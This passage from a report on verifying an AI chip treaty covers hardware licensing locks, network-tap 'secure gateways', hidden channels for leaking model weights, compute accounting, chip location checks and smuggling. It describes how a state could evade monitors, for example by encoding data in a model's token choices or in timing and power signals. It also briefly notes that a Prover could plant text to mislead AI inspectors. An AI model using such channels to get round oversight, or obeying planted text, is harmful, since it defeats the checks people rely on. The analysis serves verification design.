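A state could also lock its own chips. Petrie and colleagues describe *binding commitments*, in which an owner sets a rule that it cannot remove for a fixed period, and the hardware lets other states check that the rule is in force. Two governments might each commit for six months and promise to renew three months before the end, so that a missed renewal would give the other side three months' warning. Neither could switch off the other's chips, but each would still have to trust that the other had not found a way to break its own lock.

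Baker and colleagues suggest letting the Verifier see every licence without being able to refuse any. A small, known group of the Prover's own chips would issue the licences, and the Verifier would monitor all communication with that group. If the Prover had declared 100,000 chips but issued 105,000 licences in a week, the Verifier would learn of 5,000 undeclared chips. Because sabotage of the issuing chips could still cut off the Prover's licences, they suggest keeping spares in highly secure places.

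This removes most of the Verifier's power to coerce, but it also means the lock can only detect prohibited work, not prevent it. A Prover willing to be caught can license its forbidden run and finish it. The locks must still be as strong as before, because a chip that no longer needs a licence is never counted.

### The kill-switch dispute

In 2025 the United States and China, the two countries most likely to need an AI agreement, quarreled publicly over remotely controlled chips. Some American lawmakers were promoting a bill on chip security, and in August David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, called built-in kill switches and mandatory trackers "an open invitation for disaster" and compared them to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20, an AI chip the company sold to China,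 and to provide supporting documents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported both events in a commentary that accused Washington of turning commercial hardware into a tool for surveillance and control.

Both sides had other reasons to object. Nvidia wanted foreign customers to trust its products, and the commentary used the affair to promote Chinese technology. The commentary cited no evidence that the H20 contained a kill switch, but suspicion alone was enough for a regulator to demand proof from Nvidia. Proving that a finished chip has no hidden functions is very difficult.

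Nvidia's position also contradicts what Petrie suggested in 2024, that chip makers might welcome licensing if it let them sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. A company that expects those customers to reject a lockable chip has little reason to build one.

The dispute is weaker evidence about a treaty, because it concerned a switch that might let one country disable chips in another. An agreement could put the same locks on American and Chinese chips and require both governments to approve the rules. Ansari still expects many states to find remote disabling unacceptable if it concentrates power in one place, and considers the main objection political, not technical. The technical and political problems are hard to separate for a state considering such a treaty, because a lock strong enough to stop its rival's chips would also be strong enough to stop its own.

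## Monitoring devices outside the chip

A device that only copies and records data cannot switch off anyone's chips, so a government could accept one without giving a rival power over its hospitals or armed forces. It also does not depend on accurate reports from the AI chip. Several research groups therefore propose using separate equipment, rather than the chip itself, to verify compliance. One example is a *network tap*, which copies the data passing through a cable.

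Baker and colleagues also see practical advantages in using a separate monitoring device. Engineers can add it to servers already in use, without waiting for new chips or recalling millions of old ones. The device can be much simpler than an AI chip, its maker doesn't have to trade protection for speed, and each government can pick suppliers it trusts. Dedicated security hardware also has a poor security record, but they think these advantages make the problem considerably less severe.

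The main drawback is lower precision, so Baker and colleagues think off-chip methods suit agreements that can tolerate a small fraction of undeclared computing. An agreement is most likely to have that tolerance in its early years, before better algorithms let a small fraction do more harm.

### Where to tap the network

Inside an AI data centre, chips exchange data with their memory and with neighbouring chips, and servers exchange data with other servers. A few cables connect the building to the outside world. A tap closer to the chip records more of this data but is harder to build. Baker and colleagues compare taps on individual chips with taps on servers or larger units, and Cankaya and colleagues examine the connection to the outside world.

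| Position of the tap | What it records | Data rate | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip: links to memory or neighbouring chips | Nearly everything the chip sends and receives | Terabytes per second | Makers would have to redesign proprietary parts, some of them inside the chip's own package |
| Server, rack or larger group: network cards and switches | Traffic between servers, but not within them | About 100 gigabytes per second | The tap cannot store everything, and the data reveal less about the computation |
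| Data centre: connection to the outside | Requests, answers and files that enter or leave | About 40 gigabytes per second for the answers from 100,000 chips | The tap records nothing of the work inside |

A tap at chip or server level would fill a one-terabyte disk every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so it would have to keep random samples or analyse the data as it passes. The most precise version would also need a tap for every chip, and Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024 alone. The Verifier would then have to show that the sampled instructions and data came from the declared code and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

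Encryption is another obstacle, because confidential computing can encrypt the links between chips, and a tap on an encrypted link reveals little. The Prover would have to release the keys to computers under its own supervision or switch off confidential computing in normal operation. Two of the six layers of checks would therefore be hard to run on the same chips at the same time.

The data rate is much lower at the edge of the building. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 100,000 chips writing answers for customers together send out less data than a single chip exchanges with its memory, because the answers are tiny compared with the calculations behind them. A tap at the edge can therefore fingerprint all the traffic instead of sampling it. The tap gives no direct evidence of what the chips are doing, so Cankaya and colleagues try to make it infeasible to get the results of undeclared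 work out through the cables.

### Inside the secure gateway

Cankaya and colleagues call their device a *secure gateway*. It sits just inside the point where the data centre removes the internet encryption from incoming traffic, and all traffic to and from the servers has to pass through it.

An answer leaving the building travels in small packets. Each packet has a payload containing part of the text and a header containing addresses and other technical details. The sender can freely choose some of the numbers in the header, so the Prover could hide a message in them. At 1,000 connections a second, even one hidden bit per connection would add up to about 10 megabytes a day.

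A component called an *active warden* therefore overwrites these numbers. The replacements must be random, because hackers could predict numbers generated by a fixed rule and hijack connections. But if one side supplied the random numbers, that side could hide a message in them.

The two sides solve this with a digital coin flip. Each side's device picks a number and commits to it, for example with a fingerprint. Once both have committed, they reveal the numbers and combine them. Neither device can change its number after seeing the other's, so neither controls the result. The devices prepare these numbers in bulk so that packets do not have to wait, and the warden must use them in order. Both sides receive a copy of the warden's output and can check that it followed the order.

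The warden also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so the gaps between them carry no message. It keeps a record of its changes, about 200 bytes per connection, so replies still reach the right place.

A separate processor, which the Verifier relies on, fingerprints the payloads and sends the fingerprints out through an optical fibre. A *passive optical splitter* divides the light between two fibres, one leading to the Verifier and one to the Prover. The Prover can use its copy to check that the Verifier receives only fingerprints. Cankaya explains that the simplest splitters are just glass fibres fused together, so an inspector can check one with a microscope.

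A malicious transmitter could still hide information in the timing of the light or in its physical properties. To prevent this, the fingerprints pass through the Prover's equipment, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back into light, and can also change its timing. The Verifier may suspect this equipment of altering the fingerprints, so a second splitter returns a copy of its output to the Verifier's processor. Each side records when the fingerprints arrive, because a timestamp from the tap could hide information in its last digits.

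### What a fingerprint can give away

A fingerprint conceals data only if the data are hard to guess. Language models output *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, from a vocabulary of typically around 200,000. If the gateway fingerprinted each token separately and the rest of the message were predictable, the Verifier could identify each token by calculating all 200,000 possible fingerprints and finding the one that matched.

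Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a specialised chip making 200 trillion guesses a second could identify almost any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend either sending at least ten tokens together or making one fingerprint for a larger group of packets, which they say eliminates the problem when each group has 100 packets.

Larger groups also take less storage, but each test requires more recomputation. If the gateway made only one fingerprint a month, the Verifier would have to recompute the whole month's work to check it.

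The Verifier cannot tell from the fingerprints what kind of data they cover. Cankaya suggests that the Prover attach rough labels, for example that one series of fingerprints belongs to an answer and the next to a downloaded file. The Verifier could then choose what to test, and the test would expose a false label.

### Recomputing a sample in a sealed facility

Cankaya would put the testing facility inside the Prover's data centre, so that confidential data never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The facility might be as small as three server racks. It would contain three clusters, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster would have different suppliers, hardware and software.

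1. The Verifier sends in a random selection of fingerprints through a one-way optical link, which has a laser at one end and only a light detector at the other.
2. The Prover supplies the data behind the fingerprints, together with the settings needed to repeat the work.
3. Each cluster checks that the data match the fingerprints.
4. Each cluster repeats the computation and compares the result with what left the building.
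5. Each cluster checks the work against the rules, for example whether the model was an approved one.
6. The clusters compare their verdicts and release a result only if they agree. If they find nothing wrong, the result may be no more than the list of fingerprints they tested.

If the Prover cannot produce matching data, it fails the test outright. If the data match but the computation gives a different result, somebody has to investigate, because the Prover may have lied about the work or its settings, or the equipment may have failed.

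Repeating the work takes fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to inspect fully. Cankaya therefore divides the job between two machines. A small, simple computer that its owner trusts sends the inputs to a fast, untrusted machine but withholds the answer that the Prover claimed. Even if the fast machine contains a hardware Trojan, it has to do the computation because it has no copy of the claimed answer to return. The small computer then compares the fast machine's result with the Prover's answer.

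Because the Prover supplies the inputs and settings, it could try to hide the expected answer in them for a Trojan to find. The Verifier could make this harder by allowing only a few standard settings and repeating some of the work on a different make of chip.

Checking for forbidden uses also takes judgement. Cankaya suggests using AI systems as inspectors, but a Prover might plant text in the records to mislead them. As long as the Prover keeps the records, the Verifier can recheck them with better software, so the Prover would have to fool future inspectors too. The prospect of a later check might deter some violations, but the check would come too late to stop any that had already happened.

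### Whether the work can be repeated exactly

The test works best if an honest Prover's computation gives exactly the same answer every time. Chips can round the same sums differently, but Cankaya argues that the Prover can avoid this problem by recording the type of chip, the model's exact weights, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and it is a single whole number.

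Cankaya has written proof-of-concept software that reproduces a chip's rounding and has demonstrated it on a small language model, but it is not yet efficient. One of Baker and colleagues' interviewees warned that imitating an AI chip in software costs about 10,000 times as much as using the chip, and so is practical only on a very small scale. If the Verifier tested one request in a million, this would add 1 per cent to the cost of the original computing. The Verifier could also avoid most of this cost by using identical chips as the fast, untrusted machines.

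Cankaya and colleagues' backup plan is the *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that could let the Prover show it had done a computation correctly without revealing the private data. The Verifier would then need no computers that handle the Prover's secrets. In one demonstration, a single Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens. Thirty such chips could produce about 3,200 proofs a day, enough for their example sampling plan. But larger models take longer, and the proofs use whole-number arithmetic, which does not exactly match the rounding on AI chips.

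### Which parts each side trusts

| Part | Who relies on it | How the other side is protected |
|---|---|---|
| Active warden | Both, but neither has to trust it | Both compare its output with the agreed random numbers |
| Processor that makes the fingerprints | Verifier | The Prover receives a copy of every fingerprint and recomputes it |
| Equipment that re-sends the fingerprints | Prover | The Verifier's processor compares what went in with what came out |
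| Splitters and one-way links | Both | Both inspect them. They contain no processor |
| Small computers in the sealed facility | Each side relies on its own | Nothing leaves unless the verdicts agree |
| Fast machines that repeat the work | Nobody has to trust them | They do not receive the claimed answer |

The two sides never have to trust the same processor, because a side that distrusts a processor can check everything that processor sends. Corrupting a processor can cause a disagreement, but deceiving the other side would also require corrupting the checking equipment.

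Requiring all verdicts to agree creates another weakness, since any party can block a result. A Prover about to be caught could make its own cluster disagree and blame a fault. The disagreement would trigger an investigation, and the third party's cluster could help show which machine was wrong, but the forbidden work might continue in the meantime. The parties would need a deadline for settling such disputes, or the right to pause the chips until a dispute is settled.

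Each side still needs some processors that it trusts on its own. A device that receives data through an optical fibre contains a sophisticated chip to turn light into bits, and Cankaya says securing the supply chain for such chips takes years and expensive infrastructure, even for one country's security agencies. Unless a government already has chips it trusts, this makes it harder to meet Cankaya's target of installing the whole system within weeks or months. A country without its own chip factories would have to rely on an ally's.

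### Sharing trust instead of duplicating equipment

Baker and colleagues prefer jointly vetted devices. For the analysis, they propose *trusted clusters*, in which the Verifier would supply, guard and operate the computers and the Prover would control the room around them. The Prover would limit communications, supervise the operators and check that nobody left with a storage device. It might also need a large Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves.

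This takes less equipment than three clusters that check each other, and a harmless rounding difference between clusters cannot block a result. But the Prover's most valuable files would be on a rival's computers, and only the room and its guards would keep them secret. The Verifier would also have to trust the AI chips it used, or add other checks on their results.

Harack and colleagues combine narrow-purpose devices inside data centres with a jointly verified data centre for the confidential computations. A single shared facility would be easier to inspect and guard than a sealed room at every site. However, the Prover would have to send its data there, and Cankaya notes that this would require a transfer method that both governments consider secure.

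Cankaya recommends that researchers give much lower priority to building general processors or AI chips that two rivals can both trust. Given the record with nuclear inspection equipment, this is reasonable for fast chips, but less convincing for a simple tap, which the parties could vet and cross-check. Cankaya and colleagues agree that open designs and supply chains would add protection, although their gateway doesn't depend on them.

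### Cost, storage and prototypes

Cankaya and colleagues estimated the storage needed by assuming that 100,000 chips each produce 2,000 tokens a second all year, and that every token travels separately in about 200 bytes of formatted text. The Prover would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The hard disks would cost about €22.5 million at early 2026 prices, less than 1 per cent of the cost of a data centre with that many chips. The Verifier would store up to 200 petabytes of fingerprints.

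These figures are deliberately high. Sending tokens in groups and making fewer fingerprints could reduce storage by several orders of magnitude. But the estimate covers only answers to customers, and much else crosses the boundary, including files, remote logins and management traffic. Nobody has published the actual mix, and Cankaya's cost estimate for taps holds only if total traffic is no more than about 100 times the traffic from answers.

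The fingerprinting itself needs little hardware. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a reprogrammable chip costing about $4,000 could fingerprint 410 gigabits a second with 13 per cent of its circuits. The answers from 100,000 chips total about 320 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team could build a demonstration gateway in a few months, and that the parts would cost less than the team's time.

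The design was still a concept when it was published in June 2026. A simulation written in Python had handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second, more than 2,500 times as much. Most of the components exist separately. The German stock exchange uses 60 devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic, and researchers at Rice University built a fast active warden from a programmable network switch. Cankaya thinks a treaty would probably need a warden with its logic wired into a reprogrammable chip, and nobody has made one yet. The existing devices also only have to withstand traders and hackers, whereas a treaty's devices would have to withstand a government that owns the building they are in.

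### What could still leak through the gateway

The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. A language model often has several acceptable ways to continue a sentence, and a Prover could choose among them to encode a hidden message. Without any checks, each token could carry up to about 17 bits. Recomputing the answers catches most manipulation but has to tolerate small rounding differences, which Cankaya and colleagues estimate would still let a Prover hide about 0.1 bits per token.

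For a cluster of 200,000 chips, this comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. In the earlier example, 60,000 chips answer users' questions. At the same rates, they could leak 12 megabits a second, enough to send out the model in about eight days. This is a worst case, in which every chip is fully busy and the Prover manipulates every answer. But even a tenth of that rate would get the model out in less than three months, so the gateway does not yet prevent the kind of leak it was designed to stop.

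Exact recomputation would close most of this gap, because the Verifier would no longer have to tolerate rounding differences. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that makes a leading model's calculations repeatable, reportedly with little loss of speed. A warden could also add just enough noise to the model's choices to drown out a hidden message, but the warden would have to exchange data with the cluster for every token.

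The other leaks are much smaller. A Prover could send about 19 bits in each 10-millisecond interval on one cable, or roughly 1.9 kilobits a second, by varying the number of packets in that interval. It could send far more by changing the order of packets from different connections. A warden that enforced a fixed order and a fixed number of packets per connection would remove most of both leaks.

A Prover could also leak data by faking hardware failures and choosing the point at which each answer breaks off. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, at normal failure rates, a 200,000-chip cluster could leak only about one kilobit a day this way. The Verifier could look for unusual failure rates, and the warden could interrupt some answers at random to make the signal unreliable.

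The gateway does much less to control incoming messages. Users can type anything, so a Prover could hide instructions or data in ordinary requests. A warden might rephrase requests without changing their meaning, but this could make the service worse. Cankaya and colleagues leave this approach to future research.

### Leaks that go around the gateway

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) warns that taps are effective only if they intercept all or almost all communication. Computers can also send signals by radio, sound, heat or small changes in the electricity they draw. Spies usually use such side channels to steal an owner's secrets, but here the owner would use them to communicate secretly with its own machines.

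Cankaya considers radio and power lines the most important of these channels because they can carry the most data. Enclosures and filters can weaken a signal, and jammers can mask it with noise. Cankaya recommends starting with radio jamming and power-line filters, and thinks engineers could build the jammers from ordinary electronic parts. Nobody has yet demonstrated these defences at the scale of an AI data centre.

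The aim is to limit leaks rather than eliminate them, since Cankaya says it is much easier to keep hidden communication below kilobits per second than to reduce it to zero. At one kilobit per second, sending a one-terabyte model out of the building would take more than 250 years. But the same channel could carry almost 11 megabytes a day, about as much text as ten long novels. The limit would protect against the removal of a forbidden model but not against its secret use inside the building, because a weapon design or a list of software flaws would easily fit through the channel. Cankaya leaves open how much harm a state could do this way.

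The sealed facility needs stricter protection because the Verifier's own computers handle the Prover's secrets there, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. The facility has only three racks, which are easier to shield and guard than a whole data centre.

### Work that stays inside the building

A training run needs little contact with the outside world. Cankaya and colleagues designed the gateway mainly for chips that answer customers' questions, and in the example it suits the 60,000 chips doing that better than the 40,000 used for training. Those 40,000 could train a forbidden model for 90 days while sending almost nothing through the gateway. The Verifier would need taps on the much faster networks inside the building to follow the training. Amodo Design is testing whether passive splitters work at those speeds.

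The Prover might not need to remove the model while the agreement is in force. It could keep the weights on a disk on site until it decided to leave the agreement, then expel the inspectors and take the disk. To prevent this, the Verifier would have to account for the chips' working time by other means, such as using power meters or recomputing enough declared work to show that the chips had little time left for anything else.

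The Verifier could also order a *memory wipe*, in which it fills a machine's memory and disks with random data and then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. If the machine returns them all quickly enough, it has little room left for a hidden model. A slower machine might be fetching the pieces from somewhere else. Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of servers would take tens of minutes and wiping their disks hours. The method is at an early stage, and it cannot erase a disk that the Verifier doesn't know about.

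A gateway also cannot find an undeclared data centre, a problem that Cankaya and colleagues leave out of their design. A Prover could do forbidden work in a hidden cluster while every fingerprint from the declared data centre remained genuine.

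## False readings, false identities and hidden chips

A forbidden training run that sends almost nothing through a gateway still uses chip time and electricity, which a Verifier could measure and compare with the work the Prover declared. The Prover would try to falsify the measurements. It could also move the work to chips that the Verifier does not measure and have other machines answer the Verifier in place of those chips.

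### Adding up the work

Baker and colleagues describe three methods of compute accounting, in which the Verifier subtracts the declared work from its estimate of the total and asks the Prover to explain any large remainder.

The simplest method counts chip-hours, for example with an electricity meter on each server's power supply. The Verifier then calculates how many chip-hours the declared jobs should have taken:

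chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

*Utilisation* is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. It is well below 100 per cent, partly because chips spend time waiting for data. Training commonly reaches about 50 per cent, but utilisation varies greatly with the type of job, the hardware and the code, so the Verifier has to estimate it.

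Suppose every meter is accurate, but the Verifier believes that the jobs declared on 100,000 chips can reach at most 38 per cent of peak performance, when the Prover's engineers have secretly reached 40. The Verifier calculates that the declared work keeps all 100,000 chips busy, but it needs only 95,000 (100,000 × 38/40). The 5 per cent error hides 5,000 chips that the Prover can use for forbidden work.

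Baker and colleagues would therefore have the Verifier estimate utilisation on the high side. But if it assumed 42 per cent and an honest Prover achieved 40, the declared work would account for only about 95,200 chips, and the Prover would have to explain almost 4,800 others, even though it had used them only for declared work. The researchers suggest that the Verifier could help such a Prover make its code more efficient, perhaps for a fee, but acknowledge that this would mean giving technology to a rival.

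Better meters would not remove this error, because a wrong assumption about utilisation shifts the estimate for every chip in the same direction. Random meter errors mostly cancel out. If each of 12,500 eight-chip servers had a meter with an independent random error of 5 per cent, the total would typically be wrong by about 0.04 per cent, or 45 chips.

### Estimating work from electricity

The second method starts from the electricity the chips consume. At 700 watts each, 100,000 chips draw 70 megawatts. The Verifier multiplies the power at each moment by the number of operations the chips can do per unit of energy, and adds up the results over the period.

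The number of operations per unit of energy is hard to determine because a chip uses energy to do arithmetic, move data and stay switched on, in proportions that depend on the job. Temperature matters too. While training its Llama 3 models, Meta found that the speed of the work varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. In the example cluster, that variation equals the work of 1,000 to 2,000 chips.

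One power reading may also fit several different jobs, and a Prover could declare the least productive of them. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server could do 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B in a given time, and a second could do 200 of A or 100 of B. The Prover claims that each server did its 100-operation job, but each actually did its 200-operation job, so half the work is undeclared. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues would require Provers to assign jobs to servers in roughly the most productive way.

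Training software gives the Prover another way to hide work, because it often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, which can be faster than fetching them from memory. The repeated operations use electricity but are not counted in the declared total. If the Verifier allowed 10 per cent extra for them and the Prover did not repeat any, the Prover could hide the work of about 9,000 chips. Banning repetition would prevent this but make training considerably less efficient. Inference does not normally repeat operations, so this verification method suits the 60,000 chips that answer users' questions better than the 40,000 used for training.

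In the third method, the Verifier compares the pattern of power use or data traffic over time with the pattern it expects from the declared job. This could expose a Prover whose code was faster than the Verifier thought possible, since faster code may produce a different pattern. The Prover might respond by running the declared job in fewer chip-hours while imitating the expected pattern. Baker and colleagues think researchers should find out whether that is possible.

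An intact meter will also read too low if the Prover brings in electricity that bypasses it. Running 5,000 extra chips would take 3.5 megawatts plus power for cooling, which might come from a hidden cable or a backup generator. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors look for both and combine several cross-checks.

| Cross-check | What the Verifier compares | How the Prover might defeat it |
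|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | Time the chips were active, and time the declared jobs should have taken | Run the jobs faster than the Verifier thinks possible |
| Energy | Operations the electricity could have supported, and declared operations | Declare less productive work, or bypass the meter |
| Pattern over time | Measured power or data traffic, and the pattern expected from the job | Imitate the expected pattern with fewer chips |
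| Cooling, heat and wiring | Signs of power use around the building, and the meter readings | Hide the extra cooling and cables |
| Re-running samples | Declared results and operation counts, and the Verifier's own | Invent records that pass the test |
| Cameras and inspections | The meters and chips, and their recorded condition | Work where nobody is looking |

A meter for the whole building is cheap, but its readings include the power used by cooling and other equipment, which the Verifier has to subtract. Measuring each chip separately is more accurate but may require a redesigned server with a sensor between every chip and its power supply.

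The Prover might also claim that its chips were doing something other than AI. Baker and colleagues say that an AI company reporting $1 billion of computing on weather simulations would look suspicious. The Verifier could ask the Prover to run such work on chips not specialised for AI. Some claims, such as cryptocurrency mining, are easy to check because anyone can quickly verify the output.

### Which chip is answering

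All this accounting assumes the Verifier knows which chips are in the building. A serial number is weak evidence of a chip's identity because anyone can copy one. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that smugglers relabel chips before shipping them to China.

A secret key is harder to copy. According to NVIDIA, its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, uses one for attestation. The chip signs a report on its configuration with the key, and an NVIDIA service returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand.

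A valid signature on a fresh request proves that something holding the key answered. It proves that the chip itself answered only if the key has never left the chip. A Prover that copied the keys of 5,000 chips could put them on one ordinary computer and send the Verifier 5,000 valid replies. Even when the real chip answers, someone may have altered another part of it, such as the counter that records its work.

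A physically unclonable function gives the Prover no stored number to steal, but it has the same blind spot.

An inspector can close some of these gaps in person by picking a chip at random, disconnecting it from the network, connecting trusted equipment directly to it and sending the request. The inspector should also make the chip do a demanding computation, because the Prover could have put a small computer holding the key inside the chip's casing. If 5,000 of the 100,000 declared chips were impostors, 60 such checks would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

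### Where the chip is

Visits are slow and intrusive, so several proposals would check a chip's location remotely. A *landmark server*, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a request and measures how long the signed reply takes.

The signal travels to the chip and back, so it covers twice the distance *d* in the measured time *t*. It cannot travel faster than light, at speed *c*. Therefore 2*d* ≤ *ct*, or

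*d* ≤ *ct*/2.

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres a second in a vacuum. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the responder is at most 300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. Light in ordinary optical fibre is about a third slower, which reduces the limit to 1,000 kilometres. If the Prover is a state, the Verifier should use the 1,500-kilometre limit, because the Prover could send the signal by radio for much of the way.

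Suppose the chip is meant to be in Malaysia and the landmark server is in Kuala Lumpur. Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 16 milliseconds. A 10-millisecond reply therefore rules out Shenzhen, but a 30-millisecond reply does not show that the chip has moved, because busy networks and indirect cables also cause delays. As long as the key is still inside the chip, the Prover can make the chip seem further away than it is, but not closer.

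If the key has left the chip, the calculation is still correct, but it gives the location of whatever machine now holds the key. Additional landmark servers would only locate that machine more precisely.

Location checks are also less useful for a treaty than for export controls. An American official enforcing export controls mainly wants to know whether a chip is in China. If China is the Prover, its chips are supposed to be there, and the Verifier has to determine whether a chip is in the declared building or a secret one across town. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best. A circle of that radius covers more than 3,000 square kilometres. To place a chip within one kilometre, the Verifier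 would need a reply in under 7 microseconds, but computing a signature usually takes longer.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

American lawmakers have been trying to make location checks compulsory for exported chips since May 2025, when they introduced the Chip Security Act. The bill's Senate text gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require that the chips have built-in location verification.

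Later House drafts were more flexible. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, would have accepted landmark servers, periodic on-site audits, or certificates from an American company that still controlled the chips. An amendment the House Rules Committee (2025) published in August allowed a year and called for a mechanism that "permits location verification" with technology feasible at the time.

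The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that the bill required location verification, whereas ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that it did not force companies to install tracking technology or remote shut-off. Both can be right if an audit counts as verification.

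In early December the act was close to passing. Unnamed people quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* said congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Under the expected terms, exported chips would need either location tracking or inventory monitoring. A company might therefore comply through inventory monitoring alone, without location verification on any chip.

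Nvidia had meanwhile started to act on its own. The Decoder's *nvidia develops location tracking for ai chips* reported that the company was developing an optional feature to estimate a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require *neoclouds* (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The company called Fleet Intelligence a tool for verifying the location and identity of products, and said it would keep visiting customers to check that chips were still where they should be.

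Nvidia's technical introduction to Fleet Intelligence, published in May, supports the claim about identity better than the one about location. It describes grouping machines by the site their owner declares when enrolling them, and mentions no measurement of distance. The signed check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

The tool covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the nearly four million data-centre chips that, by one estimate, Nvidia shipped in 2023 alone. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, had not disclosed any penalty for ignoring it. The software also has to run on the customer's server, so a smuggler can choose not to install it. A missing reply is informative only if someone has a record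 of the chip and checks on it.

None of these measures was designed for a treaty. A Chinese Verifier would have little reason to trust a pass or fail result from Nvidia's servers, and a law on American exports does not cover chips in American data centres or chips made in China.

### From the factory to destruction

A treaty would need a record of every large group of chips, whoever made them. Baker and colleagues propose verifying each chip's *chain of custody*, meaning where it has been and who has held it, from manufacture to destruction. Inspectors would check random samples, and buyers of small quantities might be exempt.

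The record has to start before a chip has a serial number. Factories make many chips on one silicon wafer and discard those that do not work. If a factory made a million chips and reported that 70 per cent worked when 75 per cent did, it would have 50,000 working chips missing from the records. The Verifier would need to count wafers and watch the testing, or at least examine some of the rejects.

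After that, the owner reports each sale and move, and inspectors visit chips chosen at random. For a given number of missing chips, a larger stock requires more visits. Sixty visits were enough when 5,000 chips were missing from a cluster of 100,000. If 5,000 were missing from a national stock of two million, the Verifier would need about 1,200 visits for the same 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. The inspectors also have to arrive at short notice, before the Prover can bring a missing chip back or borrow one from elsewhere.

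Retired chips need as much attention. If chips stay in use for three years, a cluster of 100,000 chips retires about 33,000 a year. These are slower than new chips but can still train a model. A Prover could report them as scrap and move them to another building. To prevent this, inspectors could check the identities of retired chips and watch their destruction.

### Chips already sold or smuggled

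Any such record would begin with a stock of chips that nobody has tracked. Baker and colleagues think Verifiers could retroactively establish where many existing chips are and who owns them, but call this a challenge. If a country had a million chips and the sales records were wrong by 3 per cent, 30,000 could be missing from the record. Those chips could complete the forbidden run from the earlier example in 120 days, compared with 90 days for the 40,000 chips in that example.

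Smuggling makes the records less accurate. Grunewald says it usually involves a shell company or distributor in a third country, such as Malaysia, that imports the chips legally, sends them on to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to about 10,000. Transformer also cites a Financial Times investigation that found $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. That is about 33,000 chips at $30,000 each, though smuggled chips may cost more.

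More recent figures come mostly from politicians and prosecutors. Senator Mike Rounds's office says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Asianet Newsable, relaying a congressional committee's press release, reports that the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China. The department had indicted three Chinese nationals in November 2025 over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia. ZDNet Korea reports that a co-founder of Supermicro, an American server maker, was also facing charges in March. These are accusations, and court cases do not show how much smuggling goes undetected.

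Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. In June 2026 he instead told shareholders that data centres built from smuggled products would fail because they need trusted hardware, software and continuing support (The Next Web, 2026). The risk of failure may deter a small company, but a state can assign its own engineers to the problem, and a forbidden run needs the machines to work for only a few months.

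### A cluster nobody declared

Even if the Verifier could measure the 100,000 declared chips perfectly and no keys were stolen, a Prover with 33,000 smuggled chips in another building could finish the forbidden run in about 109 days. The declared cluster's accounts would balance because none of the work took place there. Reducing the measurement error from 5 per cent to zero only prevents the Prover from hiding 5,000 declared chips' worth of work.

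The hidden cluster may even be inside a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit the site during construction and compare it with the plans, as nuclear inspectors do. The inspectors would look for concealed rooms and, in data centres, for power and cooling that the declared chips do not need.

A separate building is harder to find. The Verifier could study satellite and infrared images, examine suppliers' records of cooling and electrical equipment, audit company accounts and then inspect suspicious sites. Baker and colleagues treat these methods as supplements because a careful Prover can get around each one, though this may leave other traces. For example, a state that put its data centre under water to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few companies that have built underwater data centres.

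Chain-of-custody checks would still work if the Prover spread its chips over many small sites, but only if the chips were already in the records. Licensing would not help with chips already sold, which have no locks. So for several years, the Verifier's uncertainty about hidden clusters would depend mainly on how accurately it had counted the chips that existed when the agreement began.

### What the evidence has to guarantee

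The research agendas use different equipment, but their defences against spoofing rely on the same four guarantees.

| Guarantee | What the Prover could do without it | How the agendas try to provide it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
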